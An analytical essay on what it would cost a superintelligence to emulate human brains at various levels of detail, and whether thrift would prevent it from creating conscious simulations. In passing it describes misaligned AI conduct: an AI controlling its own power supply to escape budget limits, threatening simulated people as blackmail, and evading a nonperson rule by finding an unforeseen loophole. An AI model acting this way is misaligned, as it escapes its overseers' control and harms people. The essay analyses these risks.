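Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that Colossus 2's computing hardware can draw about 946 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego's average use of 800 megawatts. Dividing that power by the hardware's peak speed gives roughly 10^-12 joules per operation. The physical minimum for an operation that erases 16 bits at room temperature is far lower, at 5 × 10^-20 joules.

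| Level | Power for one brain in real time, at Colossus 2's peak efficiency | At the physical minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 megawatt | 0.05 watts |
| 5 | 10 gigawatts | 500 watts |
| 6 | 10 terawatts | 500 kilowatts |
| 10 | 10^31 watts | 5 × 10^23 watts |

At present efficiency, energy would prevent most uses of the finer levels even if chips were free. Emulating one person at level 5 would take as much power as a dozen San Diegos, and at level 6 about half of all the energy humanity uses. Level 10 would take the output of about 26,000 Suns. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), all the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks needed just over 10 gigawatts in January 2026. That is roughly enough power for one person at level 5. Real simulations would use more energy per useful operation, because chips still draw power while waiting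 for data.

Energy supply may also slow the growth of the largest sites. Their computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, the largest site would reach 10^22 FLOP/s by about the end of 2028. The most powerful site now planned for 2028 would draw about 2,260 megawatts, only 2.4 times as much as Colossus 2. To reach 10^22 FLOP/s with that much power, chips would have to become nearly four times as efficient.

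Chips have much more room to improve over the longer term, because they now use about 20 million times the physical minimum energy. No one knows how much of that gap engineers can close. A multiplication erases many intermediate bits as well as those in its inputs, and Sandberg and Bostrom cite a finding that even the best reversible circuits of the time used a hundred times the theoretical minimum. If chips became a million times as efficient, one brain would need about a watt at level 4, 10 kilowatts at level 5 and 10 megawatts at level 6. A superintelligence with a one-gigawatt site could then emulate 100,000 people at level 5 or 100 at level 6, if it had enough memory. One brain at level 10 would still need 10^25 watts, about a fortieth of the Sun's output.

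## When is more biological detail worth its cost to a superintelligence?

A finer level of detail is worth paying for only if the extra accuracy is worth more than the extra computing. Nobody has measured how much accuracy each level adds, but suppose it were five percentage points. At current chip prices, a spiking model (level 4) would then pay for itself on predictions worth between a thousand and a million dollars. A model with ion channels (level 5) would need predictions worth at least millions, and one with cell chemistry (level 6) would usually need predictions worth billions. Cost would therefore deter a superintelligence from running molecular models in almost all cases. It is a much weaker safeguard against mind crime, because on some widely held views even a spiking emulation would be conscious.

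### The rule

Let Δa be the rise in the chance of a correct prediction when the superintelligence moves to a finer level, and ΔC the extra cost. Let V be how much better off it is when it acts on a correct prediction than on a wrong one. The finer level is worth using if

Δa × V > ΔC,

so the prediction has to be worth at least ΔC/Δa.

V can be much smaller than the sum at stake. Suppose a superintelligence wants to buy a company that is worth $120 million to it, and the owner's lowest acceptable price is either $100 million or $110 million. If it wrongly expects the higher price, it offers $110 million and overpays by $10 million. If it wrongly expects the lower price, it offers $100 million and loses a deal that would have earned it $10 million. V is therefore $10 million, and five extra percentage points of accuracy are worth $500,000. If the superintelligence would make the same offer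 whatever the forecast, V is zero.

Running a more detailed emulation means giving up whatever else the computing could have done. For a small user, a chip's rental price roughly measures the value of those other uses, because it reflects what other customers would pay for the same chip. A superintelligence with a fixed stock of chips has to compare the emulation with the best other use of those chips. The computing for one level 5 run could instead provide 10,000 level 4 runs, or let a 70-billion-parameter language model read 1,000 tokens about each of seven billion people.

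### What 100 seconds of one person would cost

A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s and rents for $2 an hour provides 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. At the roadmap's rate for level 4, emulating 100 seconds of a person's thought takes 10^20 FLOP, which costs about $56. The same 100 seconds costs about $560,000 at level 5 and about $560 million at level 6.

Two dollars an hour is near the bottom of the market for an H100, a chip of about this speed. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* gives a range of $2 to $12 an hour for on-demand rental, with a median of about $3.39. Amazon's list price for capacity reserved in advance is $5.97, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). One-year contracts are cheaper, but SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that their price rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Using the median would raise every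 figure here by 70%, which is small compared with the differences of 1,000 times or more between levels.

The table shows how much a correct prediction must be worth to justify each step, assuming each step adds five points of accuracy. The starting point is a learned predictor that takes almost no computing to run.

| Step | Extra cost at peak speed | Break-even value at peak speed | Break-even value at 1% of peak | Break-even value at 1% of peak, with corrected rates |
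|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned predictor to level 4 | $56 | $1,100 | $110,000 | $1,100 |
| Level 4 to level 5 | $560,000 | $11 million | $1.1 billion | $110 million |
| Level 5 to level 6 | $560 million | $11 billion | $1.1 trillion | $11 billion |

The third break-even column uses event-driven updating for level 4 and the corrected arithmetic for levels 5 and 6. For level 4, the saving from skipping idle synapses happens to cancel the loss from running at 1% of peak speed.

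Existing software runs level 4 at a lower efficiency than any in these columns. Fudan University's Digital Brain would need about 25,000 GPU-hours to simulate 100 seconds of activity. That would cost $50,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, although its older chips should rent for less. A correct prediction would then have to be worth $1 million to justify the run. The run would still be worth buying in the company example, where five points are worth $500,000. A level 5 run at the printed rate would narrowly fail the test at peak speed and fail by a wide margin at 1% of peak.

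All these break-even values are inversely proportional to the assumed gain in accuracy. If level 5 added one point of accuracy instead of five, a correct prediction would have to be worth $56 million at peak speed to justify the extra cost, and if it added none, the extra cost would never be justified.

A single run also predicts an uncertain choice poorly. Suppose a person would accept an offer 70% of the time. A perfect emulation would accept at the same rate, so one run would match the person's actual choice 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Taking the majority answer from eleven runs raises this to 67%, and more runs cannot raise it above 70%. The ten extra runs cost about $560 at level 4 and $5.6 million at level 5. A superintelligence that can afford only one level 5 run might therefore predict better with many level 4 runs.

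### Adding the cost of a scan

At one dollar per neuron, well below current prices, scanning a brain would cost $86 billion. If the scan were used for a single prediction and made it five percentage points more likely to be correct, V, the value of a correct prediction, would have to be $1.7 trillion to cover the cost. If the scan were used for a million predictions about the same person, it would cost $86,000 per prediction, and V would still have to be $1.7 million. Nobody knows what a scan that left the person alive would cost.

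Once the superintelligence has the scan, the resources spent on it no longer affect the choice of level. Only the additional measurements matter, such as ion channel densities for level 5 or chemical concentrations for level 6. Using typical values instead would take few resources, but they would not describe this particular person.

### Reasons to use coarser models

Evidence from single neurons suggests that accuracy gains shrink after the first few additions to a point neuron, while costs multiply. Noise also limits the total gain. If no model could predict a decision with more than 80% accuracy and level 4 already reached 78%, all the finer levels together could add at most two points. Even if level 5 added both points, it would be worth its cost only if the prediction were worth at least $28 million.

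Surrogate models, such as the one-compartment neuron built by Beck and colleagues, further weaken the case for detail because they can keep the useful effects of ion channels or dendrites with much less computation. The relevant alternative to a level 5 emulation may therefore be a level 4 emulation with better neuron models, and moving to level 5 would then add less accuracy.

### Reasons to pay for more detail

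Some predictions are worth a lot of money. If correctly predicting a head of state's response to an ultimatum were worth a trillion dollars, raising accuracy by five percentage points would be worth $50 billion. Even at 1% of peak speed, that would easily pay for level 5 and nearly pay for level 6. But a level 6 run would occupy all the world's AI chips for about six hours at peak speed, or 23 days at 1% of that. The answer could arrive too late, and renting that many chips would drive the price far above $2.

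Detail may also help in unfamiliar situations, where a surrogate has little training data to rely on. Beck and colleagues trained a network to replace a missing potassium channel. The network closely matched the real channel at voltages common in the training data but deviated at very high and very low voltages, which the neuron rarely reached. After training with one strength of injected current, it still predicted the responses to currents 40% weaker and 40% stronger. A surrogate of a whole person might likewise handle a slightly unusual negotiation but fail in a hostage crisis. A detailed model would do better only if its own equations remained accurate under those conditions.

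Cheaper computing lowers every threshold. If a dollar bought a million times as much computing, a level 5 run would cost 56 cents and a level 6 run $560. But a superintelligence would presumably find other uses for cheap computing, and the more valuable those uses were, the more it would give up by running a prediction. It would add detail freely only if it had little else worth computing.

That could happen even with a modest goal. *Superintelligence 12* gives Bostrom's example of an AI that wants only to make ten paperclips. Once it appears to have made them, its goal is always better served by becoming slightly more certain that there are ten than by stopping. If people might interfere with its paperclips, such an AI could use all its spare computing to predict them, however small the gain. A reader replied that every project has a limited budget and nobody would pay the electricity bill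 for such an indecisive machine. That is a good reason to doubt that a company would keep one running, but it wouldn't restrain an AI that controlled its own power supply.

A superintelligence could also use detailed simulations to train a surrogate model, then use the surrogate for later predictions. If a surrogate trained on a $560 million simulation makes a billion predictions, the simulation costs 56 cents per prediction. The case for this is stronger than the case for running every prediction in fine detail, because researchers could test small pieces of brain and would not have to repeat the work for each person.

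### Mixing cheap and costly models

A superintelligence could combine levels of detail. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) reviews methods that use fast models for most runs and a slow one to keep the answer accurate. Engineers use such methods when a full simulation, for example of the airflow around a wing, takes too long to repeat thousands of times.

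Suppose a superintelligence wants to know how often a person would accept an offer across the many situations that tomorrow might bring. It runs the detailed model on m of these situations and the coarse model on the same m plus many others, for a total of n. It then calculates

estimate = D_m + α(K_n − K_m).

D_m is the acceptance rate in the detailed runs, K_m is the coarse model's rate in the same situations, and K_n is the coarse model's rate in all n. If the m situations are unusually favourable, K_m will be higher than K_n, and the second term lowers the estimate. The weight α depends on how closely the two models' outputs vary together. The coarse model can be wrong on average without biasing the result, because its average error cancels in the difference between K_m and K_n.

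With the best choice of α, m and n, the computing needed for a given precision falls to the following fraction of what the detailed model would need alone:

(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√w)²

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' answers, and w is the amount of computation a coarse run takes divided by the amount a detailed run takes. At the roadmap's printed rates for levels 4 and 5, w is 0.0001.

| Correlation between the models | Reduction in computing | Coarse runs per detailed run |
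|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 58 |
| 0.9 | 5 times | 206 |
| 0.99 | 44 times | 702 |

The correlation matters far more than the price of the coarse model. Even if coarse runs were free, a correlation of 0.9 would reduce the computing by only a factor of 5.3. For example, estimating a 70% chance with a typical error of five percentage points takes about 100 level 5 runs, which cost $56 million. With a correlation of 0.9, about 19 level 5 runs and 4,000 level 4 runs would achieve the same precision for $11 million.

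However, the correlation might be low for brains. Two models could have the same odds in every situation and still produce different decisions on individual runs, because each has its own random noise. Suppose the person accepts 90% of the time in half of the situations and 10% of the time in the other half. Two models with exactly these odds but independent noise correlate at only 0.64, so mixing them reduces the computing by a factor of only 1.7. The method therefore helps most when the uncertainty comes from the person's circumstances, and least when the person could easily decide either way in the same situation.

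Peherstorfer and colleagues call this kind of combination fusion. They also describe adaptation, which uses detailed runs to correct the coarse model as the work proceeds, and filtering, which runs the detailed model only where the coarse result gives a reason to. Filtering suits forecasting well. If the superintelligence would change its plan only when the chance of acceptance falls below 50%, a coarse forecast of 95% may be good enough, while a forecast of 52% would justify a detailed run. If one case in a hundred needed a level 5 run, the average cost would be about $5,600 instead of $560,000. However, a coarse forecast can be far from 50% and still be wrong, and filtering would then skip the detailed run that could correct it. The superintelligence would have to test how large the coarse model's errors are to decide how far from 50% a forecast must be before it can safely skip the detailed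 run.

A superintelligence can use the coarse model to find the situations in which rare events are likely. Suppose an official would leak a document on one day in 10,000. Seeing 100 leaks would take about a million one-day runs of the detailed model. If leaks in the coarse runs mostly follow a public humiliation, the superintelligence can run the detailed model mainly on days with a humiliation and give those runs less weight to reflect how rare such days are. A few hundred detailed runs might then be enough, provided some are of ordinary days, in case leaks have another cause that the coarse model doesn't capture.

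These methods preserve the accuracy of the detailed model, but that model may not represent the person accurately. Peherstorfer and colleagues define the detailed model as one that is accurate enough for the task, and nobody has such a model of a human brain. If the level 5 model is biased, mixing will reproduce its bias with less computation.

### The argument about mind crime

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could harm vast numbers of simulated conscious beings without doing anything visible in the outside world. One motive for simulating people is to learn about human psychology. According to *Superintelligence 12*, he also considers that an AI might threaten to mistreat simulated people as blackmail, or create simulations to make outsiders unsure whether they are simulated themselves.

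In the 2008 essay *Nonperson Predicates*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why accurate prediction alone might lead an AI to create a person. To explain human behaviour, an AI has to predict everything people do, including their talk about having experiences. The most accurate model of a person may produce such talk for much the same reasons that the person does, so it may be a person too. The AI might also test millions or trillions of versions of the model and delete each one that the evidence contradicts.

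Saving computing can increase these numbers. In the mixing example, the superintelligence predicted one decision using 19 detailed runs and 4,000 coarse ones instead of 100 detailed runs. If the coarse models are conscious too, this raises the total simulated experience from under three hours to nearly five days.

Arbital calls stopping and erasing a conscious program murder. This seems too strong for a 100-second run of someone whose original is still alive or whose saved state remains on disk, since the loss may be closer to a short period of amnesia. Suffering during the run is harder to dismiss. An emulation used to find out how someone would react to the death of their child may have to go through the grief.

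Yudkowsky proposed a safeguard that he called a nonperson predicate, a test that certifies some programs as definitely not people. The test may fail to certify some programs that are not people, but it must never certify a person. Arbital adds that it must also approve models good enough to be useful, since a test that approved only an empty program would be safe but worthless. An AI might also evade the test. If a rule forbade the obvious ways of modelling people, an AI searching for the next most accurate method could find one that amounted to a person in a form the rule's designers had not foreseen.

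When a reader suggested something like letting the AI solve the problem after it becomes superintelligent, Yudkowsky answered that the AI would have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious along the way. Another reader proposed banning only the running of certain models, so that the AI could still reason about their mathematical properties. Yudkowsky agreed that this was an important distinction. The distinction would help when there is a shortcut, such as a formula for the average behaviour of a large population of neurons. But for many complicated programs, nobody knows a faster way to find out what they do than to run them.

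Some predictions don't require a model of a mind. If a donor has always given more after a handwritten letter, a forecaster can use that pattern without representing what the donor thinks or feels. Arbital suggests building AIs that do not model minds in detail, since some important tasks may not require it. This would protect against mind crime only as long as simple patterns were accurate enough. Yudkowsky also warns against assuming that a model is safe because it represents some parts of a person abstractly, since the parts still interact and the whole system might be conscious.

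The online essay *Mental Models Of People Can Be People* would draw the boundary even more widely, so that it could include characters an author imagines. It argues that a lack of sense data can't disqualify a character from being a person, because a human cut off from every sense and given only abstract information would still be one. That point is sound, but an imagined character might still lack the memory, continuity or internal complexity that consciousness requires.

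### Which levels would theories of consciousness count?

Functionalism holds that mental states depend on what a system's parts do and how they affect one another, not on what they are made of. Closer To Truth's *Bostrom's Computational Functionalism* attributes a computational version of this view to Bostrom, in which running the right computation is enough for consciousness. Sandberg and Bostrom say that producing a conscious mind by emulation assumes multiple realisability, meaning that different physical systems can have the same mental state.

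A critic in Times Higher Education objected that Bostrom conflates the claim that consciousness is possible in something other than neurons with the claim that it is a kind of software. The critic is right that the first does not logically imply the second. An artificial brain made of physical parts could be conscious even if a program describing those parts could not.

The table applies several well-known views to an emulation on an ordinary computer.

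| View | What consciousness depends on | Spiking emulation (level 4) | Molecular emulation (level 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | The right computation | Conscious, if spikes and synapses capture that computation | Conscious |
| Global workspace theory, read as functionalism | Making information available to many mental processes at once | Conscious, if it reproduces this sharing | Conscious |
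| Integrated information theory | How strongly the machine's physical parts affect one another as a whole | Not conscious | Not conscious |
| Biological views | Properties of living tissue | Not conscious | Not conscious |
| Penrose and Hameroff's quantum theory | Physical quantum events in microtubules | Not conscious | Not conscious |

The level of detail matters only in the first two rows. A functionalist who thinks feelings depend on neuromodulators might deny that a bare spiking model is fully conscious, but adding a few chemical variables would remove the objection. On the other three views, finer detail doesn't help, because the computer still lacks the physical properties those views require.

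Under integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, whether an emulation is conscious depends on the hardware. The theory's supporters argue that the parts of a conventional computer are too weakly integrated to form one conscious whole, whatever program it runs. A chip whose physical circuits connect to one another as neurons do might be integrated enough. Such chips might also run spiking models more efficiently, so a superintelligence that used them to save money could bring its emulation closer to consciousness, according to this theory, without changing the level of detail.

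An emulation that copied the causes of a person's speech would say it was conscious whichever of these theories was true, so apparently successful emulations would be less persuasive evidence for multiple realisability than Sandberg and Bostrom suggest.

### Does thrift prevent mind crime?

At the roadmap's rate, 100 seconds of a level 10 emulation would cost about $6 × 10^26, trillions of times the world's annual output. A superintelligence trying to save money would therefore leave out molecules long before it left out neurons. On functionalist views, leaving out molecules would not protect against creating a conscious mind, since even a $56 spiking emulation could be conscious.

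Using surrogates for individual neurons would do little to change this. If each surrogate responded to its inputs as the original neuron did, the network would keep the pattern of causes and effects that functionalists care about. A learned predictor of the whole person is more likely to avoid mind crime, because it might go from a situation to a likely answer without reproducing the steps in between. But training a model to predict people doesn't determine how it makes its predictions, and a very accurate one might learn to reproduce some of their reasoning.

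Saving money therefore protects people inside a computation only if it leads the superintelligence to use models more abstract than emulations. It often would, because a language model can answer a question for a small fraction of a cent. But even rare emulations could add up to a lot of simulated experience. Suppose a superintelligence made a trillion predictions a year and, for one in every million, ran 100 level 4 emulations of 100 simulated seconds each. The runs would contain about 320 years of simulated experience and cost $5.6 billion at peak speed.

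A superintelligence that cared about this harm could add it to the cost in the rule. If it thought each run had a 10% chance of being a person, and valued the harm to that person at $1 million, the expected harm would be $100,000 per run, about 1,800 times the $56 cost of the computing. With a five-point gain, even a prediction that needed only one run would have to be worth $2 million, instead of the $1,100 that would be enough if the superintelligence gave the harm no weight.
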